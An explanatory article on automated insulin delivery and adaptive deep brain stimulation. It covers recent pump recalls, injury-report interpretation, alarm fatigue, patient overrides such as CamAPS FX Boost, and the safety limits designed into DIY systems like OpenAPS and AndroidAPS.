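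The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for the Mobi describes a software fault that could trigger Malfunction 12 by falsely detecting a motor failure. The motor only makes the pump vibrate during alerts, according to *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026) on Recall Atlas, a site that copies FDA recall entries. The malfunction still stopped insulin delivery, and MedTech Dive reports that Tandem knew of four serious injuries by 4 November 2025.

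If a pump's speaker breaks, it would probably be safer for most users if the pump continued at the basal rate, with repeated warnings on the screen and phone, until they could switch to a backup. A later blockage might go unnoticed for hours, but shutting down would interrupt treatment immediately and for certain. The pump would also have to alert the user to the shutdown without its loudest alarm.

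A lost signal is easier to design for in adaptive brain stimulation than in automated insulin delivery, because the stimulator still delivers a current between two limits that a clinician has already judged acceptable.

### Leaks the pump cannot detect

The Omnipod 5 recall of March 2026 involved Pods that kept running while insulin leaked into their casings. Damage during manufacturing had left a small tear in the soft tube inside these Pods. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 ACE Pump* (2026) lists 49 affected lots and 1,240,115 units. By 17 April, Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026) notice.

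Two alerts might warn the user of an insulin leak, but neither detects the leak itself. If enough insulin reaches the electronics to cause a short circuit, the Pod sounds a hazard alarm and stops all delivery. Persistent high glucose can also set off the alert for prolonged maximum delivery. A smaller leak may trigger neither.

When insulin leaks, the controller also overestimates how much the person has received. If a Pod pumps out two units and half leaks, the software counts two units when only one can act. It therefore forecasts a larger fall in glucose than will occur and withholds insulin the person needs. As glucose stays high, the algorithm increases delivery, but half of each increase leaks too.

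A leaking Pod could still cause errors after it is replaced. Omnipod 5 bases its adaptive basal rate on the insulin it records as delivered, including any that leaked, so a working replacement could start with a basal rate and a maximum that are both too high. The algorithm would soon cut back in response to the user's glucose readings, so the risk is probably modest.

Switching to manual mode would not have helped, because the programmed basal insulin would have leaked through the same tear, as meal and correction boluses did. The fallbacks described above replace missing information, so they could not make up for the lost insulin. Insulet told users to stop using any affected Pod immediately and switch to one from an unaffected lot.

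Insulet announced a separate recall on 26 May. This time the tear was just above the skin, where a user might notice dampness or the smell of insulin. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notice for these Pods records 24 serious injuries and no deaths by 20 May. The recall also covered two older Omnipod systems that have no automated dosing, so the algorithm was not the cause. In both cases, the FDA advised users not to rely only on alerts to detect problems.

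### What the injury counts can show

Manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. These reports show that a type of failure occurs outside the laboratory, and they can justify a recall long before anyone measures how common it is, but they do not prove that the device caused every reported injury. People with diabetes sometimes develop very high glucose or ketoacidosis even when their equipment works perfectly, and someone who later learns that their Pod came from a recalled lot may reasonably attribute such an episode to it.

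Reports also miss cases. A user with a slow leak might blame high glucose on a large meal or a cold and never contact the company. "No deaths reported" therefore means that nobody had linked a death to the fault and reported it by that date.

Publicity also changes the number of reported cases. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet recalls certain Omnipod 5 pumps over insulin leak risks* gives the company's first count as 18 serious cases. The total reached 476 about five weeks later, after Insulet had written to users and added more lots to the recall. Much of the increase probably came from people recognizing earlier problems, though some may have been injured in the meantime. The count for Abbott's sensors rose more slowly, from 736 serious injuries on 14 November in the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT* to 860 in January, while deaths stayed at seven.

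University of Washington's *Tandem insulin pump error prompts urgent correction* lists 700 adverse events for the t:slim X2's speaker fault, including 59 that involved injuries. Counting all 700 as injuries would overstate the harm almost twelvefold.

None of these counts measures the risk per user. Dividing 476 by 1.24 million Pods would be misleading because the FDA does not say how many Pods were torn or how many people had worn one. A Pod lasts about three days, so one person uses roughly 120 a year. The Mobi's higher count also does not show that its fault was more dangerous than the Omnipod's. Comparing the two would require the number of people using each faulty product, the time they spent on it and a consistent way of finding injuries.

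### Alarms and exits from automation

A cautious system can switch out of automated mode whenever its information is doubtful, but users then get less of the treatment they chose. The MiniMed 670G, the first hybrid closed loop on the market, showed how much they could lose. It needed regular fingerstick readings to calibrate its sensor and often prompted users for more to keep it in Auto Mode. Medtronic's starter guide described Manual Mode as any time the pump was not in Auto Mode, so users could end up in it without choosing it.

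In *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (2019), Lal, Basina, Maahs and colleagues followed 79 people who had started automatic mode on the 670G. Within a year, 26 (33%) had stopped using it. Sensor problems were the main reason for 62% of those who stopped. Others had trouble getting supplies, feared low glucose, preferred injections or found the system did not suit their sports.

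Messer, Berget, Vigers and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern among young people in *Real world hybrid closed-loop discontinuation*. Of 92 who began using the system, 28 had stopped using automation within six months, most of them after the third month. They rated calibration, the number of alarms and the time the system took as its worst features. The odds of stopping were 2.7 times higher for each additional percentage point of HbA1c at the start, so the people who could have benefited most were also the most likely to stop.

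Both studies were small and tested one early product. Its unreliable sensor caused many of the alarms, so neither study can separate the burden of the alarms from that of the sensor. But both show why time in range during automation is an incomplete measure of a device. When a safeguard leads a third of users to return to manual dosing, those users also lose the protection automation gives them at night.

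Frequent alarms also cause alarm fatigue, in which people who hear many alarms that require no action respond more slowly, silence them or ignore them. Suppose a pump has one real blockage every two months and a false occlusion alarm every three days. About 20 of every 21 alarms are then false, so the user has good reason to expect that the next one will be too. On the affected Mobi pumps, insulin stayed off until the user responded, so each false alarm interrupted treatment and gave the user another reason to distrust the alarms they had to respond to in order to restart it.

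Later systems require less work from users. Newer sensors, including those for Control-IQ and the 780G, need no routine fingerstick calibration. Control-IQ restarts by itself after a gap in the data, and the 780G needs only one fingerstick reading to return to automatic mode. Since its 2026 update, Omnipod 5 no longer exits to manual mode.

A system that stays in automated mode longer may also act on wrong information for longer, and a user who has learned to dismiss alerts may dismiss one caused by a leaking Pod. Insulet's change is probably still an improvement, since manual mode would not fix a leak or a bad sensor either. Among other questions about the 2026 update, Close Concerns, a diabetes industry newsletter, asked how much it reduces exits from automated mode in everyday use.

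## When can the patient overrule the device?

An insulin pump user can usually overrule the controller at any time and order a dose far larger than the software would give on its own. A patient with an adaptive stimulator can pause the adaptation, but the current then goes to a level that a clinician chose. Insulin users have more control partly because they often have information the controller lacks, such as that a meal or a run is about to start, and have to act on it within minutes.

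### The controls on each device

| What the user wants | Automated insulin delivery | Adaptive brain stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| More treatment now | Request a bolus, or switch on Boost in CamAPS FX | Pause, if the fixed level is above the present current |
| Less treatment for a while | Choose an exercise mode or a higher temporary target | Pause, if the fixed level is below the present current |
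| No treatment | Suspend insulin | Turn stimulation off |
| Treatment without automation | Switch to manual mode | Pause |

A manual bolus is the most powerful of these controls, and the controller can respond to one only by giving less insulin afterward. The iLet is unusual in not offering manual boluses.

Exercise modes are a milder form of override. Control-IQ's raises the glucose range but leaves automatic correction boluses on. A higher target reduces only future insulin, so it does little about a lunch bolus that is still acting when exercise starts. *What training and support do people need to make optimal use* (Lawton, Kyle and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 adults in Scotland who had used Control-IQ for six to 12 months. Many had experienced high or low glucose during everyday activities such as gardening, and wanted more advice on whether and when to use the exercise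 mode.

Suspending the pump stops basal insulin too, so a user who forgets to restart it runs the same risk of ketoacidosis as one whose pump has failed. Manual mode is safer for long periods because the programmed basal rates continue. Some systems also switch to manual mode on their own, but a user who makes the switch can choose when to do it and prepare.

According to Medtronic's *Percept PC Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) patient handbook*, patients control brain stimulation with a handset and a separate communicator that links it to the implant. They can turn stimulation off, but the handbook warns them to talk to their clinician first because symptoms may return, which can be a medical emergency for some people. The handbook gives no such warning about pausing the adaptive mode, since stimulation continues at the fixed level.

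Suppose a patient's device can vary the stimulation current between 1.8 and 2.3 mA, and pausing adaptation sets it to 2.0 mA. Pausing raises the current if it was at the lower limit and reduces it if it was at the upper limit. The current stays at 2.0 mA until the patient resumes adaptation, regardless of any changes in their medication levels.

Clinicians can also let patients raise and lower stimulation with arrows or choose between preset "groups" of settings, though some patients get neither option. The handbook describes these as general controls, and its page on adaptive therapy mentions only pausing and resuming. Adaptive mode is unavailable during an MRI scan, so the patient either selects a group the clinician has set up for scans or turns stimulation off.

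All of these overrides require the handset. According to the FDA summary, brain stimulation is contraindicated for anyone who cannot operate the patient controls and has nobody to help.

### Asking for more insulin without choosing the dose

Boost, a mode in the CamAPS FX app, lets the user report that they need more insulin than usual but leaves the dosing to the algorithm, whereas most overrides replace the controller's decision with the user's. Ware, Wilinska and colleagues (2022) explain in *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* that the built-in limits on automatic delivery can be too tight during a minor illness, before a menstrual period or after a high-fat meal.

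The user switches Boost on and chooses how long it lasts. The app then increases automated insulin by about 35% but still adjusts it as glucose changes. Boost becomes inactive once glucose reaches the target, even if time remains. The opposite mode, Ease off, raises the target, reduces automated insulin and stops delivery whenever glucose is below 126 mg/dL.

If the algorithm would have delivered 2 units an hour, Boost raises that to roughly 2.7. When glucose starts to fall and the algorithm would cut delivery to 0.5, Boost raises that to about 0.7. A user who had taken a manual bolus instead would already have all of that insulin in their body, and a user in manual mode would get no automatic reduction. Boost is therefore far from a full takeover, because the user supplies only one piece of information and the manufacturer has fixed how much it can change delivery.

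Ware and colleagues checked whether the extra insulin caused more lows. They used data from four clinical trials in which people aged 1 to 80 had used the app at home for eight weeks, and compared days when Boost was on for at least 30 minutes with days when it wasn't used. The analysis covered the 76 people who had at least ten days of each kind, with 1,785 Boost days and 2,148 days without it. On Boost days, Boost was typically active for 103 minutes.

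| Average per day | Boost days | Days without Boost | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 3.18% | 3.28% | −0.10 points (−0.28 to 0.07) |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 0.60% | 0.57% | 0.03 points (−0.04 to 0.09) |
| Time above 300 mg/dL | 2.37% | 0.98% | 1.39 points (1.01 to 1.77) |
| Time in range | 69.1% | 78.6% | −9.5 points (−11.8 to −7.2) |

The upper end of the first interval, 0.07 points, is about one minute a day, so any average increase in time below 70 was probably tiny. Glucose was higher on Boost days, most likely because high glucose led people to switch the mode on, though the trials did not record their reasons.

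That pattern also slightly weakens the safety result. Days with high glucose might normally have fewer lows, so equal time below 70 could hide a small increase caused by Boost. Ware and colleagues point out that they counted by calendar day, so if someone used Boost at 11 p.m. and had a low at 1 a.m., the low was counted toward the next day. The ten-day minimum also left out anyone who tried Boost a few times and gave it up, perhaps after a bad low.

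The analysis suggests that Boost is reasonably safe for people who use it regularly. It cannot show whether Boost lowers glucose better than a manual correction. That would take a trial that assigned people to one or the other when their glucose was high. Boost depends on the sensor as much as the rest of the algorithm does. If the sensor reads too high, a user may switch on Boost to treat a high that doesn't exist, and the app will add about a third to a dose that was already too large.

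### How overrides cause harm

Most severe lows reported among CamAPS FX users appeared to follow oversized manual boluses. A user can take too much insulin by correcting a high that the device is already correcting.

Suppose glucose is 220 mg/dL, one unit of insulin lowers it by 40 mg/dL, and Control-IQ has just delivered an automatic correction of 1.65 units. Ten minutes later the reading has barely moved, so the user takes another 2.75 units, a full correction to 110 mg/dL that ignores the automatic dose. Together the two doses would lower glucose by 176 mg/dL, to 44 mg/dL. The controller would stop basal insulin once it predicted the low, but this might not act quickly enough to prevent it. A bolus calculator that subtracts insulin on board would have suggested only 1.1 units.

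Control-IQ waits an hour after any bolus before giving an automatic correction, so someone who takes a little insulin every 50 minutes never gets one. They may not realize that their manual doses have replaced the automatic corrections.

Invented carbohydrate entries are riskier because they can bypass the calculator's protection. Calculators generally subtract insulin on board from the part of a dose that corrects high glucose, but not from the part that covers food. If a user takes one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, a false entry of 30 grams produces three units, which would lower glucose by 120 mg/dL with no food to balance them. The false meal also stays in the device's records, where it can mislead a clinician trying to explain the user's repeated lows.

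Users did nothing unreasonable to trigger the Omnipod 5's decimal-point fault. According to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, the app ignored a decimal point if it was the first character of a bolus. Someone who typed ".2" to get 0.2 units saw a request for 2 units, 10 times the intended dose, and ".20" could become 20 units, 100 times the intended dose.

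Insulet began the recall on 7 November 2023. It covered 28,919 devices in the United States, and two injuries and no deaths were reported. Insulet released a corrected version of the app on 7 December, and from 20 December the app would not work until the user had installed that version. The FDA recall record lists the cause as software design.

Until the update arrived, the main protection was users noticing the wrong dose themselves. It appeared on the calculator screen and again on the confirmation screen, and Insulet told customers to check the dose there because the system would always deliver the amount displayed. But people who confirm several boluses a day get used to tapping through these screens without reading them.

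The limits on automatic delivery did not apply, because the user had apparently asked for the dose. If each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, 20 units would lower it by 800 mg/dL, and suspending a basal rate of one unit an hour would offset only a twentieth of the dose each hour. A personal maximum for boluses can block 20 units but not 2, because 2 units is an ordinary dose for many adults. The fault arose when users changed a dose the calculator had suggested, so the app could have compared the entered dose with the suggested one. A warning whenever the entry was several times the suggestion might have caught many of the errors.

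A related problem turned up in the iPhone version in May 2025. According to itsrecalled's *Insulet Corporation recalls Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System, iOS Application*, the software did not recognize a comma as a decimal separator. Some users who had changed their phone's regional settings could not enter a decimal. The FDA put this recall in Class II, which is less serious than the Class I it gave the Android fault.

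### Trust and the habit of stepping in

Many people with diabetes have adjusted their own insulin for decades, and some find it hard to stop. One person Lawton and colleagues interviewed had to "fight the machine" for a couple of months because it acted without them. Others gave themselves extra insulin as soon as their glucose started to rise, without consciously deciding to. One thought the system would do much better "if I could stop tinkering". Another panicked when their glucose fell sharply after meals and turned the system off.

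Users with badly chosen settings do have good reason to intervene, though. Most of the 22 needed several changes to their basal rates, correction factors or meal ratios before Control-IQ worked well, and one reported that their glucose control got worse at first. It is hard to recognize when the settings are good enough to leave alone, and many participants relied on research nurses to tell them. Ordinary clinics may not have the staff to provide this help.

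Trust tends to grow as people see results. Hagan, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Use of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Systems*, interviewed 14 users and 12 partners from a pilot program in England's National Health Service. Many, including partners, doubted the technology at first but gained confidence from the users' glucose graphs and falling HbA1c. However, the sample included no one who had stopped using the system. In the pilot as a whole, 8.8% stopped, for reasons that included lack of trust or anxiety.

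Good past results are a sensible reason to trust the algorithm, but they are weak evidence that a newly inserted sensor is accurate. Users can also be content with automation and still notice its faults. In *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*, 82% of respondents were happy for the system to control their glucose, while 27% thought it responded poorly, especially to high glucose.

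Some people feel more in control when they can customize the system. A 31-year-old woman quoted in *Improved Glycemia and Quality of Life Among Loop Users* preferred her do-it-yourself system to a commercial one because it was more flexible and "more in my control". She felt in control partly because the system stopped her insulin when her glucose was going low, without her having to make the decision herself.

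The opposite worry is that people will lose the skill to manage without automation. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Nefs, 2022) lists overreliance, deskilling and distrust among the new challenges these devices bring. If a pump fails, the user has to calculate and inject their own doses, possibly after years of rarely doing so.

There is little evidence on how much skill people lose. An AID user interviewed for *Comparison of AID users and non-users regarding glycemic control and diabetes distress* was sure they could return to insulin pens "from one day to the next", though it would make life harder. They may be right, but people are poor judges of skills they seldom use. A better test would be to give long-term users a set of glucose readings and meals, ask them to work out the doses by hand, and repeat the exercise a year later.

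### How much control do stimulation patients want?

Researchers seem to worry about patients' control over brain stimulation more than many patients do. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57% of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about autonomy and control. One thought the issue would be more serious in psychiatric treatment, because people regard a tremor as a malfunction but their mood as part of who they are. In *Staying in the Loop*, Goering, Klein and colleagues similarly argue that a device that adjusts itself may take the person "out of the loop" in areas where conscious control seems central to agency.

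The best evidence from patients concerns constant stimulation. In *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) recruited 52 people with Parkinson's and interviewed them before surgery and three and six months after it. Patients wanted less control over the stimulator once they had lived with it, although the researchers had expected them to want more. The table shows how many of the 39 people with complete interviews expressed each view. Many expressed more than one, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

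| View | Before surgery | 3 months after | 6 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted primary control of the settings | 48.7% | 51.2% | 30.8% |
| Wanted to share control with the clinical team | 46.2% | 33.3% | 48.7% |
| Wanted no control beyond on and off | 53.8% | 59.0% | 76.9% |

Over the same period, patients felt more in control of their lives. Those whose sense of control grew more tended to lose more interest in controlling the stimulator, although the correlation was modest (−0.31). One explanation is that they had wanted to control the settings only as a way to control their bodies. Many also trusted the team's expertise or feared harming themselves.

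These findings may not carry over to aDBS. Patients have little reason to interfere with a constant setting that works well, but an adaptive device changes the current all day and can change it wrongly. Merner and colleagues also asked about control of "the programming", which sounds like a technician's job. A patient who doesn't want to do that job might still want a button that slightly increases the current.

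### Should patients be able to move their own limits?

The most practical reason to let patients overrule the device is to avoid delay. A patient whose current is stuck at the lower limit may have to wait for an appointment, and some of the people Merner and colleagues interviewed wanted control partly to avoid the travel. Benjamin Stecher went back to cDBS partly because he wanted to make small adjustments himself. Patients can also feel slowness or notice a fall, neither of which the device measures. They can usually undo a bad adjustment, because the effects of stimulation wear off quickly.

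The main objection is that stimulation can affect the judgment a patient would use to adjust it. If a high current makes a patient elated or impulsive, they may not see a problem that needs correcting. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, argue that such treatment can influence both a patient's capacity to make a medical decision and the option they choose. The review *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* lists a 2021 study by Mosley and colleagues whose title opens with the quotation "Woe Betides Anybody Who Tries to Turn me Down". They interviewed ten Parkinson's patients about psychiatric symptoms after stimulation.

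Letting patients change the current limits could also cause a technical problem. More current usually weakens the beta rhythm, so a new limit may shift the signal away from the thresholds the clinician chose. The device could then spend even more of the day at one limit.

Both objections apply much more strongly to the upper limit than to the lower one. A patient who raised the upper limit could reach a current that no clinician had tested on them. If they could raise only the lower limit, and never past the upper one, they would receive only currents that the controller could already deliver. They might receive a higher current for longer than they should, and develop involuntary movements when their medication took effect, but they could lower the limit again.

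A clinician could therefore reasonably let suitable patients raise the lower limit, with the device recording each change for the next visit. Each increase would have to be small, because 0.2 mA is about a third of the average range in the Berlin patients. People with a history of mood or impulse problems after stimulation would be poor candidates.

To decide who is suitable, Meier and D'Sa propose using the reversibility of stimulation to find out what a patient authentically prefers. A clinician could ask about raising the current limit while the current is low and again while it is high. A patient who wants the higher limit in both states has a stronger claim to it than one who wants it only when the current is high.

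## What limits did do-it-yourself builders put in their own insulin systems?

The people who built the first do-it-yourself (DIY) insulin systems expected their software to fail at times, so they allowed it to make only changes that a user could offset by eating something sweet. This limit works well for a short fault while the user is awake. For a fault that lasts all night, the protection depends mostly on how much insulin on board the software is allowed to build up.

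### From a louder alarm to a closed loop

Dana Lewis, an American with type 1 diabetes, used to sleep through the alarms on her glucose sensor. She recalled in an interview for Quantified Self's *Do It Yourself Diabetes* that the manufacturers didn't seem to have a solution. She wanted the readings on a computer, partly so that Scott Leibrand, then her boyfriend, could see them from his home 20 miles away.

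In November 2013 Lewis saw a tweet by John Costik, who had gotten the data off his son's sensor. According to the magazine Make: (2017), Costik helped her get started, and within a year she and Leibrand had moved from custom alarms to software that sent commands to her insulin pump. They later founded OpenAPS, the Open Artificial Pancreas System. Their first closed loop more likely dates from 2014 than from fall 2013, the date in the project's launch statement. The earlier date would leave almost no time for the alarms that came first.

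At that point, an American could buy a pump that stopped insulin when glucose was low but not one that automatically added any. OpenAPS estimated in its launch statement that systems then doing well in trials were at least three years from FDA approval. This was too pessimistic, since the project started in 2015 and the FDA approved the MiniMed 670G in September 2016. Besides slow progress, *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* lists cost and lack of customization among the frustrations behind the movement, which took the hashtag #WeAreNotWaiting as its name.

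The builders used pumps and sensors already on the market. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* describes the first system, which ran on a minicomputer with a radio stick that communicated with the pump. Programmer Ben West had written open-source code that could read the records of Medtronic pumps and send dosing commands to the models that accepted them.

Two other systems followed. One was Loop, an iPhone app that Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and others developed in 2015. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) explains that Loop first worked only with Medtronic pumps that could receive "unsecure remote commands", so it depended on a weakness in the pumps' security. Loop began to support the Omnipod in April 2019.

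AndroidAPS, now usually called AAPS, is an Android phone app. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* describes the OpenAPS algorithm as the app's centerpiece. No medical authority regulates AAPS, and its developers tell users that running it is essentially "a medical experiment on yourself". They expect all users to build the app themselves so that they understand how it works.

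### Rules for software that might fail

The first OpenAPS algorithm, oref0 (short for "OpenAPS Reference Design Zero"), runs on a computer outside the pump, and the radio link between them can drop at any moment. Each command therefore has to be safe even if it is the last one the pump receives. OpenAPS published the rules that follow from this, with the reason for each.

Every five minutes, oref0 reads the sensor and the pump's records and forecasts where glucose will end up. It uses the settings the patient already has and the arithmetic of an ordinary bolus calculator:

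eventual glucose = current glucose − (insulin sensitivity factor × insulin on board)

Suppose glucose is 180 mg/dL, one unit of insulin is on board, the sensitivity factor is 40 mg/dL per unit, and the target is 110. Eventual glucose is 140, so the person needs another 0.75 units. The software delivers this by raising the basal rate for 30 minutes. If the scheduled rate is 0.8 units an hour, the temporary rate is 2.3.

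A bolus would be quicker, but oref0 cannot give one. Pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally not how often they deliver one, so a bug that repeated a bolus command could give a lethal amount of insulin. A 2-unit bolus every five minutes would add up to 24 units in an hour. Repeating a temporary basal command only extends it. If the software sent a command for 2.3 units an hour every five minutes, the pump would still deliver only 2.3 units in an hour.

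Temporary rates also expire after 30 minutes. The pump then returns to the scheduled basal rate, even if the computer has crashed or the user has left it in another room. This protects against too little insulin as well as too much, because a command to stop delivery expires too.

Another rule applies when the glucose trend and the forecast conflict. Suppose glucose is 90 mg/dL and rising, but one unit of insulin still active gives a forecast of 50. Something the formula does not include, such as food, may be raising glucose. In this situation, oref0 cancels any temporary rate, which returns the pump to its scheduled basal rate, and waits. Stopping insulin would be the more cautious response to a possible low, but the scheduled rate is what the person would have received without automation. If glucose falls below a threshold, by default 30 mg/dL under the target range, the software sets the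 basal rate to zero for as long as glucose is not rising.

The algorithm also makes an exception for boluses the user gives, because its forecast makes little sense just after one. If someone whose glucose is 110 mg/dL takes three units for lunch, the formula predicts an impossible −10 mg/dL. Without the exception, the software would stop basal insulin after nearly every meal bolus. Instead, it leaves the basal rate alone at first and returns to normal operation over the next hour or two, unless glucose drops below the threshold or starts to fall unexpectedly fast. The exception delays the response to a bolus that is too large.

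### A ceiling that food can offset

The broadest rule is that oref0 must never deliver insulin faster than the user can easily counteract with fast-acting carbohydrate, such as juice or glucose tablets. The temporary basal rate cannot exceed the lowest of three values:

- the maximum temporary rate set on the pump
- three times the highest scheduled basal rate of the day
- four times the current scheduled rate

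If the pump maximum is 4 units an hour, the highest scheduled rate is 1.0 and the current rate is 0.8, then three times the highest rate is 3.0 and four times the current rate is 3.2. The ceiling is the lowest of the three limits, 3.0 units an hour. If the scheduled rate fell to 0.3 later in the night, four times the current rate would be 1.2, and the ceiling would fall to 1.2 units an hour.

At 3.0 units an hour, the person gets 2.2 units an hour more than their scheduled rate, or 1.1 extra units in 30 minutes. If their sensitivity factor is 40 mg/dL per unit, the extra insulin would eventually lower their glucose by 44 mg/dL. If one unit covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, they would need 11 grams to offset it, a little less than a small glass of juice contains. In a more sensitive person, with a factor of 60 mg/dL and 15 grams per unit, the same insulin would lower glucose by 66 mg/dL and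 take 16.5 grams to offset.

OpenAPS concludes that users could prevent any harm from even the worst malfunction by eating extra carbohydrate, as people with type 1 diabetes already have to do every day or two. The numbers support this for a single 30-minute command.

A bug in oref0 could bypass the two lower limits, because the software calculates them itself, but the pump would still reject any rate above its own maximum of 4 units an hour. At that rate, half an hour would deliver 1.6 extra units of insulin, which 16 grams of carbohydrate would offset for the first person.

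### When the user is asleep

A sleeping person does not eat and may not notice that anything is wrong. The assumption that the user will respond is weakest for people like Lewis, who started the project because alarms did not wake her.

If the computer crashes, the user can usually sleep through it safely. The last command expires within half an hour, and a person who would otherwise have stayed at 120 mg/dL would end up at about 76. A fault that keeps renewing the high rate is a harder case. If a sensor read about 400 mg/dL all night while true glucose was normal, the software would set the maximum rate every time it ran, replacing each 30-minute rate before it could expire.

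The table shows the result after eight hours for the person with a sensitivity factor of 40, if the scheduled rate stays at 0.8 units an hour.

| Fault | Limit on insulin on board | Extra insulin | Carbohydrate to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crashes just after ordering the maximum | Any | At most 1.1 units | 11 g |
| Sensor reads 400 all night | None | 17.6 units | 176 g |
| Sensor reads 400 all night | 2 units | About 7 units | About 70 g |
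| Sensor reads 400 all night | 0 units, the default | None | None |

Without a limit on insulin on board, 17.6 extra units could kill the person. The ceiling would still spread the insulin over hours, giving someone time to intervene, but that would not help a person who slept until morning.

OpenAPS uploads sensor and pump data whenever it has an internet connection, so that a parent or partner could see a low and wake the user. But they would see the same false reading of 400, and would have to notice how much insulin the pump was delivering to suspect a fault.

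### What the insulin-on-board limit adds

OpenAPS introduced its limit on insulin on board because most pumps' bolus calculators counted only insulin from boluses and missed any that the software had added by raising the basal rate. Suppose the software has added 1.5 units and glucose is still 200 mg/dL. The pump's calculator counts no insulin on board and suggests 2.25 units to bring glucose down to 110. Together, the two amounts would lower glucose by 150 mg/dL, to 50.

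The setting, called maximum IOB, limits how much of this uncounted insulin the software can build up. At the default of zero, the software can reduce insulin when it predicts a low and later make up for what it withheld, but it cannot add insulin just because glucose is high. A new installation therefore works much like the predictive suspension systems that Medtronic was selling. A sensor that reads too high cannot make it give more than the person's normal basal insulin.

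Anyone who wants the system to treat high glucose has to raise the limit and accept some of this risk. In the example, even a limit of 2 units allows about 7 extra units overnight, because the software replaces insulin as the body absorbs it. This estimate uses the same absorption model that Bertachi and colleagues used. The extra insulin would eventually lower glucose by almost 300 mg/dL. The limit slows the overdose considerably, but someone or something would still have to interrupt it while the user sleeps.

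The limit also depends on the software that enforces it. If a bug kept sending high rates regardless of insulin on board, only the pump's own maximum would apply. At 4 units an hour, the person would receive almost 26 extra units in eight hours. Setting a lower maximum on the pump would reduce this excess but would also restrict treatment on nights when the person needed more insulin.

Like the commercial caps, these limits do not protect against a sensor that reads too low all night. The expiry rule would not help while the computer was running, because the software would keep renewing its command to stop insulin as long as the reading wasn't rising. The person in the example could miss 6.4 units by morning and be at risk of ketoacidosis, and food cannot make up for missing insulin.

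### Fixed limits in AndroidAPS

The limits in oref0 are multiples of each person's own basal settings, so they depend on those settings being correct. If a teenager enters a basal rate of 4.0 units an hour instead of 0.4, the limit of three times the highest rate becomes 12 units an hour instead of 1.2. AAPS keeps the same multipliers by default and adds hard limits, written into the code, for five types of patient. The hard limit for a teenager would hold the temporary rate to 5 units an hour, which is still far too much for this person.

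The table lists the main limits. The app has two limits on insulin on board because its older meal algorithm counts only insulin from basal changes, while the newer one, which can give small automatic boluses, counts all insulin.

| Patient type | Maximum basal rate (units an hour) | Maximum bolus (units) | Maximum insulin on board, basal only (units) | Maximum insulin on board, all insulin (units) |
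|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Teenager | 5 | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| Adult | 10 | 17 | 7 | 22 |
| Insulin-resistant adult | 12 | 25 | 12 | 30 |
| Pregnant | 25 | 60 | 25 | 70 |

Like the maximums built into pumps, these hard limits are loose for most users. A small child whose highest basal rate is 0.2 units an hour would normally have a ceiling of 0.6, well below the hard limit of 2. Users can set lower maximums of their own. They also select the patient type, so a parent who picks "adult" for a child raises all the hard limits.

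For the newer algorithm, the developers suggest a starting limit on insulin on board equal to an average meal bolus plus three times the highest basal rate. For someone with an average bolus of 5 units and a highest basal rate of 1.0 unit per hour, the limit is 8 units. This leaves room for corrections after a meal, but when no meal insulin is on board, the software could in principle use all 8 units for corrections. With a sensitivity factor of 40 mg/dL per unit, that would lower glucose by 320 mg/dL. Bertachi and colleagues used a lower cap at night because of the same problem.

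AAPS also rejects some settings that would distort its calculations. It does not accept an insulin duration under five hours, because a shorter setting can make the software treat insulin as finished while it is still working. Medtronic's pumps allow two hours, although their algorithms may use the number differently.

An optional feature called Autosens estimates from recent readings whether the person has become more or less sensitive to insulin, then adjusts the settings. By default, it can lower the basal rate to 70% of its usual value but raise it to only 120%. A run of false readings can therefore reduce insulin more than it can increase it.

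If AAPS detects duplicate sensor readings, it switches to a mode in which the limit on insulin on board is zero. The software can then reduce insulin but can't add extra to correct high glucose. This is a good response to a sensor frozen at a high value, but the check would not detect a sensor that reads too high and keeps changing.

These protections depend on the phone's security. AAPS's developers warn that once a phone is paired with a pump, it "can instruct the pump to do anything", and they tell users not to install games or other unnecessary apps that might carry malware. The hard limits restrict only what the algorithm can order, so they would not stop another program that gained control of the pump connection. Users with enough technical skill can also change the limits in the source code.

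### Earning more automation

New AAPS users unlock the app's functions in stages by completing ten objectives. Its developers say they based the starting limits on years of watching new users make mistakes. The stages and waiting times below come from AAPS's *Completing the Objectives*.

| Objective | What the user does | What the software can do | Mandatory wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Connects the devices, practices the controls and passes an exam | Suggest basal changes | None |
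| 4 | Carries out at least 20 suggested changes by hand | Suggest basal changes | 7 days |
| 5 | Studies how the app reaches its suggestions and sets a maximum basal rate | Suggest basal changes | None |
| 6 | Checks that the settings are accurate | Reduce insulin, and make up for what it withheld | 5 days |
| 7 | Gradually raises the limit on insulin on board | Add insulin to treat high glucose | 1 day |
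| 8 | Reviews the settings again | Adjust for changes in insulin sensitivity | 7 days |
| 9 | Studies small automatic boluses | Give those boluses | 28 days |
| 10 | Writes a simple automation rule | Follow the user's rules, such as a lower target before breakfast | 28 days |

The first eight objectives take about six weeks, and the last two can take another three months. The order resembles the development of commercial products, which withheld insulin before they added it. It lets AAPS users find a badly chosen basal rate before the software can overcorrect a high reading.

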